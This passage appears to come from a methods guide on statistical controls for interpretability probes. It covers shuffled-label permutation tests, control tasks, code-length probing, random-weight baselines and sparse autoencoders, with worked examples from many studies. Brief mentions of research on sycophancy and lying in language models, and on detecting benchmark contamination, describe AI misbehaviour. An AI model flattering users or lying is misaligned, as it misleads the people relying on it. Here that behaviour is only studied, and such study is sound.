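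Splitting the data leaves less for each step, so the choice of layer or head becomes less stable. For religion and party, the same head ranked first in 87 of 200 random splits. For race and religion, chance largely determined which head ranked first.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

A permutation test measures how well the whole search would do by chance:

1. Run the search with the real labels and record the best score.
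2. Shuffle the labels, refit the probe at every layer, and again record the best score, whichever layer it comes from.
3. Repeat the second step B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

The formula adds one to both counts because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real result is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results, so p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single shuffle that does at least as well as the real labels raises it to 0.095.

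Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher trains truth probes at 40 layers and tests them on 60 true and 60 false statements. The best AUROC is 0.62, at layer 23. The researcher then repeats the search on 999 shuffles, which begin as follows:

| Labels | AUROC at layer 23 | Best AUROC at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.62 | 0.62 (layer 23) |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.47 | 0.58 (layer 9) |
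| Shuffle 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 (layer 31) |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 (layer 12) |

At least one layer reaches 0.62 in 211 of the 999 shuffles, so the corrected p-value is (1 + 211)/1,000 = 0.212. A search over 40 layers would do this well by chance about one time in five. Layer 23 itself reaches 0.62 in only 11 shuffles, and its naive p-value of (1 + 11)/1,000 = 0.012 looks significant only because it leaves out the search. To reach a corrected p-value of 0.05, the best AUROC would have to be about 0.65, which 49 of the shuffles reach. The researcher could still test layer 23 alone on new statements without correcting for the search.

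A Bonferroni correction would give an adjusted p-value of 40 × 0.012 = 0.48. The permutation test is less strict because it accounts for the correlation between layers, as long as each shuffle uses the same labels at every layer.

It also needs far fewer shuffles than a separate test for each layer. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) compared probes at 21 layers using 100 label shuffles and applied Holm's method. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, which Holm's method multiplies by 21 to give 0.21, so no layer could have reached significance at the 0.05 level. That would have required at least 419 shuffles. Testing 204,800 units in the same way would require about 4.1 million shuffles.

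Each shuffle must repeat the final selection as well as the individual tests. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines studies that compare every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and report the highest similarity. Larger models tend to have more layers, which gives the search more chances to find a high value, and their wider layers also raise some similarity scores by chance. With one common measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. With another, based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. In simulations, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated results.

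### The chance floor in the Bielik study

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) applied this kind of test to four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He gave the models questions about 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones, and used probes at every layer to predict from the last token of the question whether the athlete was famous.

Brzezinka shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept the best layer's score each time. The chance floor, set at the 95th percentile of these scores, was between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the model. A single shuffle gave only 0.62 to 0.64. The chance scores averaged about 0.65, and one shuffle cannot show where the top 5% of them begin.

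The floor was far above 0.5 partly because Brzezinka reported the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. With 84 athletes, this alone raises the average chance score at a single layer to about 0.55. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest, can also make chance results vary more than the standard formula predicts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) ran its entire procedure on noise to measure this and used a standard deviation 1.4 times the one the formula gives.

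The real probes reached 0.99 to 1.00, so the correction didn't change the main result. It mattered more when Brzezinka tried to predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. In the largest model, the probe reached 0.929, compared with 0.744 for the shuffle. But the comparison used only one shuffle, and the model had given wrong information about only nine of the 42 athletes. Brzezinka calls this result suggestive. Several other probes in this part of the study scored below their single-shuffle floors.

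A permutation test corrects only for the choices it repeats in each shuffle. Brzezinka also measured how concentrated each layer's activations were, after clipping extreme values at the 99th percentile. For one measure in the smallest model, this cut-off gave a best AUROC of 0.944, while three alternatives gave 0.89 to 0.91. The shuffles repeated the choice of layer and measure, but not the choice of cut-off. The omission probably matters little here, because the signal was strong with every cut-off. However, researchers who try several settings and keep the best should include all of them in the shuffled searches.

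### Which labels can be shuffled with which

A shuffle should swap only labels that would be interchangeable if the activations carried no information about the property. In matched pairs, for example, one sentence is true and the other false, so the only valid swap is within a pair.

Vicidomini used such a paired-swap test on 45 pairs of common facts. Each shuffle randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs, then repeated the search over 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a grouped split. The real AUROC was 0.938. The best AUROC from each shuffled search averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. None of the 200 shuffles reached 0.938, so p = 1/201 (about 0.005). A harder set of statements, with an AUROC of only 0.638, gave the same p-value, because 0.005 is the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can produce.

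Shuffling the labels freely would sometimes mark both sentences about the Sun as true. The two classes would then differ in topic. This would add noise that the real comparison doesn't have and probably make the test too strict.

In other designs, free shuffling makes the test too easy to pass. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to find the parts of a protein that form a pocket where another molecule can bind. Some proteins have larger pockets than others, so the paper shuffled labels only within each protein. Moving labels between proteins would also have changed the pocket sizes, which would have lowered the scores that probes reach by chance and so the threshold for the real labels.

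Repeated measurements can cause the same problem. Robbani tested the effect of changing activations on 12 pairs of demographic groups, with 20 questions for each pair. Results for the same pair tend to rise and fall together, so Robbani reversed the signs of all 20 results for a pair together, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 arrangements. Treating the 240 results as independent would have made the chance results vary too little, so ordinary differences between pairs could have looked significant.

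The same rule applies when researchers shuffle parts of a model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested whether the same attention heads matter for sycophancy and for lying. In one small model, the two behaviours shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. But if the important heads for both behaviours cluster in the same few layers, that alone will produce some overlap. The study therefore shuffled heads only within their own layer. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way.

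### Subtracting a surface baseline

Shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with any confound. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the activations are related to the labels, but the relationship may come entirely from a confound such as wording.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, encountered this problem when trying to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. A probe might separate benchmark questions from unseen ones simply because their wording differs. An obvious solution is to subtract the accuracy of a surface baseline:

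excess separability = probe accuracy at a layer − baseline accuracy

The baseline used features such as text length, character sequences and averaged embeddings. Braun took the largest excess over this baseline at any layer and compared it with the same maximum computed on shuffled labels.

In simulations where the two sets of questions differed only on the surface, this test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. The actual rate was 3% with 96 baseline features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the baseline less accurate because it had to estimate more weights from the same number of texts. The probe's advantage therefore grew, although the activations contained nothing new. The shuffles did not reveal the problem, because they also removed the surface difference and left both classifiers near 50% accuracy.

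Braun then tested how accuracy changes with depth instead of its overall level. The new statistic is a weighted sum of the accuracy at each layer. The weights sum to zero, so the baseline, which is the same at every layer, cancels out. However, differences in wording can become easier for probes to detect in later layers, and in one simulation this produced false positives 72% of the time. Braun therefore split the unseen questions into two groups with different wording, measured how well probes separated these groups at each layer, and subtracted that pattern. This reduced the false positive rate to 5%.

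The correction was noisy on real models. One of four tests of models that had trained on known benchmark questions gave p = 0.0075. But the correction depended on how the unseen questions were split, and it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled results did. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion about whether the model had seen the questions. A permutation test that treats an estimated correction as exact can therefore be too easy to pass, even if it shuffles the labels properly.

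The probe also has to be refitted after each shuffle of the labels. When Braun kept the fitted probe and only resampled the texts, the false-positive rate reached 9%, compared with 2% to 3% for shuffles with refitting. Refitting can be fast in ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, because the predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations. The matrix therefore needs computing only once. With 2,000 texts, computing it took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe from scratch each time would have taken about 1.9 hours.

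### Requiring several layers in a row

To find where in a model a property first becomes readable, researchers often look for the first layer at which the probe's score exceeds the chance threshold. They may also require the score to stay above the threshold for several layers in a row, to avoid reporting a single layer that passed by luck. This rule offers much less protection when neighbouring layers share noise.

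If 48 layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one layer would pass about 91% of the time, but three in a row only about 0.5%. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured the actual rates on shuffled labels in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They used the same shuffle at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers. At least one layer passed in about 70% of the shuffled runs, and three in a row passed in 12% to 17%. Correlation makes it less likely that any layer passes by chance, but when one does, its neighbours are more likely to pass too.

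The researchers also tested the rule on simulated data with 65 layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20. With strongly correlated noise, the three-layer rule placed the signal's start at layer 1. A five-layer rule found the correct layer, and on the shuffled labels in Boltz-1 it gave false positives only 4% to 7% of the time. The right number of layers for the rule depends on how strongly neighbouring layers are correlated, so it may differ in other models.

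With the real labels, the probes exceeded the threshold at all 48 layers. The rule therefore identified the first layer as the start for every group of proteins, so it could not show whether pockets become readable earlier in some groups than in others.

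## Comparing with shuffled labels, control tasks and networks with random weights

A permutation test can show that activations are related to a label, but an untrained network can pass it too. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) trained a probe on activations from the language model Qwen3-32B with random weights, to predict how an AI agent's actions in customer-service tasks depend on one another. The probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.755, and a test with 200 shuffles of the labels gave p < 0.005. This is probably because the agent usually finds the customer, looks up the purchase, and then changes or cancels it, in that order. A classifier given only the positions of the actions reached 0.792, and random layers still pass on information about position.

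Shuffling the labels breaks every relation between text and label at once, while other comparisons test one explanation at a time. Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise labels word by word. Baselines on the text or the embeddings show how well the labels can be predicted from the tokens alone, and networks with random weights show what the architecture produces without training.

### Memorising labels word by word

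Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. "Cat" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can detect "cat" in the activation can memorise the label for that word. It will also be right on held-out sentences, because they contain many of the same words. Shuffling the labels does not reveal this memorisation, because "cat" then no longer has a consistent label to memorise.

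Some researchers shuffle only the training labels and test the probe on the real ones. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used this check on probes for concepts such as ambition and envy. Even a probe that memorises well should score near chance, because memorising shuffled labels doesn't help it predict the real ones. The check can therefore expose an error in the evaluation, but it is a poor test of memorisation. They also compressed the activations so that each probe had fewer than 80 weights, and accuracy remained good. This second check is more informative because a probe that small can memorise much less.

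Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. They drew a random part-of-speech tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. The 45 tags were about as common as in the real data. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define:

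selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word embeddings, using about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
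| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy over the linear probe by only 0.1 percentage points on the real tags, but by 21.6 on the random tags. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from memorisation. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not help. Even the linear probe memorised 71.2% of the random tags.

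Hewitt and Liang also probed for each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. The control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: its parent was always itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity is not comparable between this task and the earlier one, because the probe had to memorize one of only three rules per word here and one of 45 tags there.

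A control task should match whatever the probe might memorise. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, gave random labels to pairs and triples of words when the property depended on them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the correct answer. This happened more often for activations at early positions, so position was the likely shortcut. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so position alone does not explain their success.

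### What high selectivity leaves open

Selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because word identity is easier to read there. The second layer does not necessarily represent parts of speech better. Its selectivity is higher only because accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2% to 65.2%, which could also happen in a layer that merely made words harder to recognise.

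*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. Its probe uses a prompt to get the tag from the language model itself. This probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned less itself than ordinary probes do. Each word's random tag is fixed, so a network that clearly represents each word makes the control task easier.

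High selectivity is also possible without trained layers. Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. Trained embeddings tend to place similar words close together, which helps a probe learn real tags but not random ones. High selectivity is therefore some evidence that a probe is not just memorising, but it does not show that the layer under study contributed anything.

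### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy when one has found a simple rule and the other has memorised thousands of cases. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that separates them. It is the number of bits Alice would need to send Bob all the labels if both had the activations but only Alice had the labels. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take few bits.

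Bob also needs the probe. In the *online code*, he trains it himself as the labels arrive. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

The sum covers all labels after the first block, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

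Suppose there are 1,000 true-or-false labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. If the property is easy to learn, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on the first block and 0.99 after the second, for a total of 100 + 61 + 7 = 168 bits. If the probe has to memorise, those probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits. The final accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels could be the same in both cases.

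The alternative is the *variational code*, in which Alice sends a description of the probe's weights and then the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, so training favours a simple probe and removes unnecessary units.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. They gave the code length in thousands of bits (kbits):

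| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a word's embedding completely determines its random tag, whereas its real tag may depend on the sentence. The random tags still took almost twice as many bits to encode. On the first layer, the variational method reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

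Code length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the embeddings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Researchers using code length still have to choose the type of probe and how to train it.

They then replaced ELMo's layers with random ones and kept its trained embeddings. For parts of speech, the online codelength was 462 kbits with the embeddings, 294 with the random layers and 192 with the first trained layer. The random layers thus achieved 62% of the trained layer's saving over the embeddings, probably because they mix in information from neighbouring words. For grammatical phrases, the codelengths were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kbits, so the random layers achieved only 12% of the saving. With the variational code, this share is 53%. The two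 codes usually give the same ranking of networks, but their estimates of how much training contributed can differ widely.

### An activation contains no more information than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and an activation R:

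I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. Subtracting a probe's average loss from H(T) gives the same lower bound that Harding uses on the information the activation carries about the property, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, and whether the probe "finds" the property or "learns" it doesn't matter.

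A network computes its activations R from the text S by a fixed procedure, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). If no two texts produce the same activations, the text can in principle be recovered from them, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S) by the same argument. The two quantities are then equal, which means that under this definition BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does.

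The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, so a perfect probe would get the same score on a trained network, an untrained one and the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we can use perfect probes to learn about language but not about the network.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes comparing an activation, R, with a simplified version, c(R), that keeps only some of the information, such as which word it came from. The *gain*, I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), is how much more information the activation gives about a linguistic property, T, than the simplified version does. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, reduced it to 0.39. The estimated gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty.

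BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because the activation determines the word, so the probe on BERT must have missed information that was present. BERT did better on the grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, but its largest gain there was only 12%, in English.

The negative gains show that even strong probes measure both how much information there is and how easily they can extract it from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously. They also point out that remembering which words are nouns is part of knowing a language, so a probe that cannot memorise may miss something the network has learned.

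### Choosing the probe

The right probe depends on the claim. To show that some information is present, researchers should use the strongest probe they can, but they will learn little about training from the result. To show that the network has made a property easy to read, they need to limit the probe and state the limit in the claim, for example "a linear probe can read this property after 2,000 examples". Linear probes are a reasonable default, since later layers usually start by taking weighted sums of the activations and could pick up the same direction in that step. Researchers should apply the same limits to the trained network and to every null comparison. Selectivity, code length or accuracy at several training-set sizes can then show how much of the score might come from memorisation.

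If the text already reveals part of the answer, *conditional probing* can show what the activations add. Researchers train one probe on a simple baseline, such as position, and another on the baseline together with the activations, then compare their scores. For a version of Qwen3-32B with random weights, position alone gave an AUROC of 0.792, and adding the activations lowered it to 0.738. The extra inputs made it easier for the probe to overfit and added no useful information. Adding a trained network's activations also makes overfitting easier, so a small drop in score does not prove that they add nothing.

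### Testing BERT and Pythia against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested three probing results against networks with random weights. For each result, it trained the same kind of probe on 100 random networks and computed a p-value the same way as for shuffled labels.

The *sentiment* test used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. No layer of BERT was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to them. The result is therefore weak evidence that training contributed nothing, and a larger test might have shown a difference.

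The task also made it hard for trained layers to outperform random ones. Even in a random network, each word has its own vector, and a probe with enough labelled reviews can learn which of these arbitrary vectors indicate a negative review. But a probe on a random network can't recognise "dreadful" as negative if that word never appeared in the probe's training data. Testing on reviews whose sentiment words are new to the probe would make any benefit of training the network easier to detect.

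In the *part-of-speech* test, the researchers used 500 sentences and probed each word separately. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only there was it significantly higher than in the random networks. The advantage over random networks was also much smaller than over always guessing the most common tag. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of this information is available from the tokens and is still present after random layers.

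In the *place* test, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), roughly 100 standard deviations better than random guessing. The random layers lowered R² to about 0.38. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training the layers clearly improved the result.

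A difference of 25 standard deviations can still be small if the random networks differ little from one another. If the standard deviation of their R² were 0.003, for example, a difference of 0.075 would be 25 standard deviations.

Other properties separate trained and random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in the activations of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The average AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 after randomisation. No feature reached 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in Mistral. The paper attributes the random networks' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random version of each model, so the experiment does not show how much these scores vary from one randomisation to another.

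### When a trained network does no better than a random one

If a probe reads a property no better from a trained network than from networks with random weights, there is no evidence from that probe and those data that training made the property easier to read. The property may still be readable from the trained network's activations, and the network may even use it, because a network can use information that its architecture passes on from the text. A network may also make no use of a property that training made easier to read.

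*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to read properties such as size and drug-likeness from the activations of a network that designs molecules. The researchers then applied the same probes to an untrained copy of the network, using 32,054 molecules. For every property, the score on the untrained copy was within 0.036 of the score on the trained network. The score for drug-likeness was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it.

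The network clearly learned something in training, because only the trained version could generate useful molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that the probes did not detect what the network had learned, and that nobody should cite them as evidence of learned chemistry. To detect this learning, researchers would need to probe for a property that is hard to read from a molecule's description but useful for designing molecules.

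Training can make a confound, such as the topic or format of a text, easier to read from the activations. A probe that relies on the confound will then do better on the trained network than on one with random weights, so this comparison does not replace matched data.

### Choosing which network to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the null network to fit the question. The main options remove different things:

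| Comparison | What it preserves | What an advantage for the original network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Training made the property easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the embeddings learned as well | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| One layer or block random | Everything learned elsewhere | The weights in that block matter |
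| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training made the property easier to read |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles | The property lines up with individual units |

A fully random network is the weakest baseline for a claim about a particular layer. If the trained embeddings already contain the property, every layer above them may beat that baseline without contributing anything. The place test avoided this problem by keeping the trained embeddings. Randomising a single block tests a narrower claim, but it gives the trained layers above that block inputs unlike those in training. A drop in a later layer's score may therefore come from this disruption rather than from the loss of specific content.

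The scale of the random weights also matters because it affects how strongly the layers mix information from different tokens. Marks's test of XOR directions therefore shuffled the trained weights within each matrix, which keeps their distribution. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) added artificial signals to the activations of trained and random networks and tested whether probes could locate them. It scaled each signal to the typical size of that network's activations, but notes that signals scaled this way may still disrupt the networks to different degrees.

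Rotating the activations is useless as a null for linear probes. If Q is a rotation, then w · h = (Qw) · (Qh), so for every direction w that reads a property from h, Qw reads it equally well from the rotated activations. But rotation does change what each unit measures. If a single neuron tracks a property much better than any coordinate does after random rotations, that supports a claim about the neuron. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random matrix to compress each activation to 64 combinations of units, and notes that this isn't a chance baseline because the combinations retain some of the original information.

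Checkpoints saved during training show when a property becomes readable. In the introspection experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model's probe accuracy rose from 18.3% before training to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens of text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, probed the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia for three properties that all seemed perfectly readable at the end of training:

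| Property | Probe accuracy before training | Probe accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Whether the first or second person named receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is larger | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Only the first result is good evidence of learning. In the second task, each pair of prompts had the same tokens in a different order, so counting tokens could not give the answer, and even an untrained network must have passed on information about word order. In the third task, the same numbers appeared in both training and test pairs, so the probe could learn a value for each number from its token. The trained model chose the larger number only 63% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on all three tasks, so comparing with them alone would have made all three results look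 equally convincing.

### Controlling for token frequency and length

He and colleagues also tested whether Pythia's *readout* groups words by meaning. The readout is the network's last weight matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score for a possible next token is the dot product of its row and the final activation. A probe trained on these rows can pick up spurious correlations, just as one trained on activations can. For instance, if the names of animals are shorter or rarer than most words, a probe might separate them by length or frequency instead of meaning.

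The researchers took 35 categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For each category, they trained a probe on two-thirds of the tokens to tell members from non-members, then tested it on the rest. They did this at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The median accuracy, adjusted so that guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. Accuracy started at chance because the probe had not seen the test tokens, and a new token's random vector contains no information about its meaning. Random vectors can be useful to a probe on film reviews, because the training and test reviews share many words.

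Three controls addressed the simpler explanations:

- A probe used only each token's frequency, length, spacing and type, and the size of its row.
- Random sets of tokens, matched to the category on the same properties, took the place of the real category.
- The researchers shuffled labels only among tokens that were similar in these properties.

The first control predicted some categories well early in training, so a rise in accuracy alone would have been ambiguous. From step 512 of 143,000, the readout probes had a higher median accuracy than this control. By the same step, probe accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of both the matched sets and the shuffled labels for 33 of the 35 categories, and by step 1,000 it did for all 35. These thresholds are imprecise because each percentile came from only 20 random draws. At the end of training, though, the median accuracy was 0.272 above the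 median threshold, too large a gap for that imprecision to explain.

The tokens were not fully independent, because forms of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", have separate rows. For 37% of the category members in the test sets, the training set contained another form of the same word. When He and colleagues kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841. The category of nouns for relations stayed at 0.500 throughout. Its 24 tokens came from only 14 words, and the probe had succeeded on it only because the training set contained variants of the test words.

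## Testing features and descriptions that are found without labels

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property in advance. Researchers also let an algorithm find directions in unlabelled activations, then ask what each direction represents. This can turn up properties that nobody thought to look for. But with no labels to shuffle, a null comparison has to randomise something else, such as the network or part of the algorithm.

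### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common algorithm of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Its encoder converts an activation h into a list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, one for each *latent*, and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, d, and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b:

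ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance penalises a poor copy of the activation, and the sum, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many latents. Some designs drop the sum and keep the k largest latent values for each activation, setting the rest to zero.

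Suppose a layer has two units and the activation is (3, 4). An SAE with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can write this as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. If the network stores "cat" in one unit and "happy" in the other, and the two often occur together, the SAE may therefore learn a "happy cat" latent, even though the network doesn't store "happy cat" as a separate feature. The objective favours short descriptions of the activations, whether or not they match the network's features.

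Researchers usually judge the copy by its explained variance, which is 1 if the copy is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always giving the average activation.

### How another model describes each latent

An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model writes the descriptions. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 of the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then gets the description and 100 test texts, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

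A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active. It does not show that the network learned or uses the property, and the description may leave out what matters for the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not include "John".

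### Why a large set of latents invites spurious readings

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 units per layer. With so many latents, some will match almost any property by chance, and the matches can look perfect because each latent is rarely active.

Suppose a researcher runs 150 true and 150 false statements through the model, and each latent is active on ten of them, regardless of whether they are true. The probability that all ten are true is about 0.0008, so about 60 latents would be active only on true statements. If each latent were active on five statements instead, about 2,200 would be active only on true ones. Finding a latent that is active only on true statements is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also reports how many statements activated it and how many latents were searched.

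Automated descriptions leave more room for spurious patterns, because the language model generates its hypothesis only after it has been given the texts, and fifteen texts usually have something in common. Scoring the description on further texts limits this problem, as held-out data do for a probe, but it does not show whether the common theme comes from the network's training or from the texts themselves.

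### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each:

- *All weights random.* The researchers replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.
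- *Trained embeddings, random layers.* They kept the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and randomised the rest.
- *Before training.* They used the weights with which Pythia's own training began.
- *Noise control.* They kept the trained network but gave it a fresh random vector for each token, so that "cat" had a different embedding every time it occurred.

Llama-3.1-70B described 100 sampled latents from each SAE. In the main scoring task, the scoring model saw texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent.

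The noise control scored close to chance, but SAEs on random networks scored much closer to those on trained networks than to the control. SAEs on random networks did relatively poorly at the smallest model sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations also didn't clearly distinguish trained networks from random ones. The results were similar with ten times as much training text and with different numbers of latents.

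Loss recovered, a standard measure, compares how well a network predicts text from the SAE's copies of its activations and from the original activations. It doesn't help here because a random network predicts text badly from either.

### Why random networks produce readable latents

Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. If an embedding is a sum of a few features, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

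Wh = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂)

After a random layer, the features have new directions but are active on the same texts, so an SAE can find them much as it could before.

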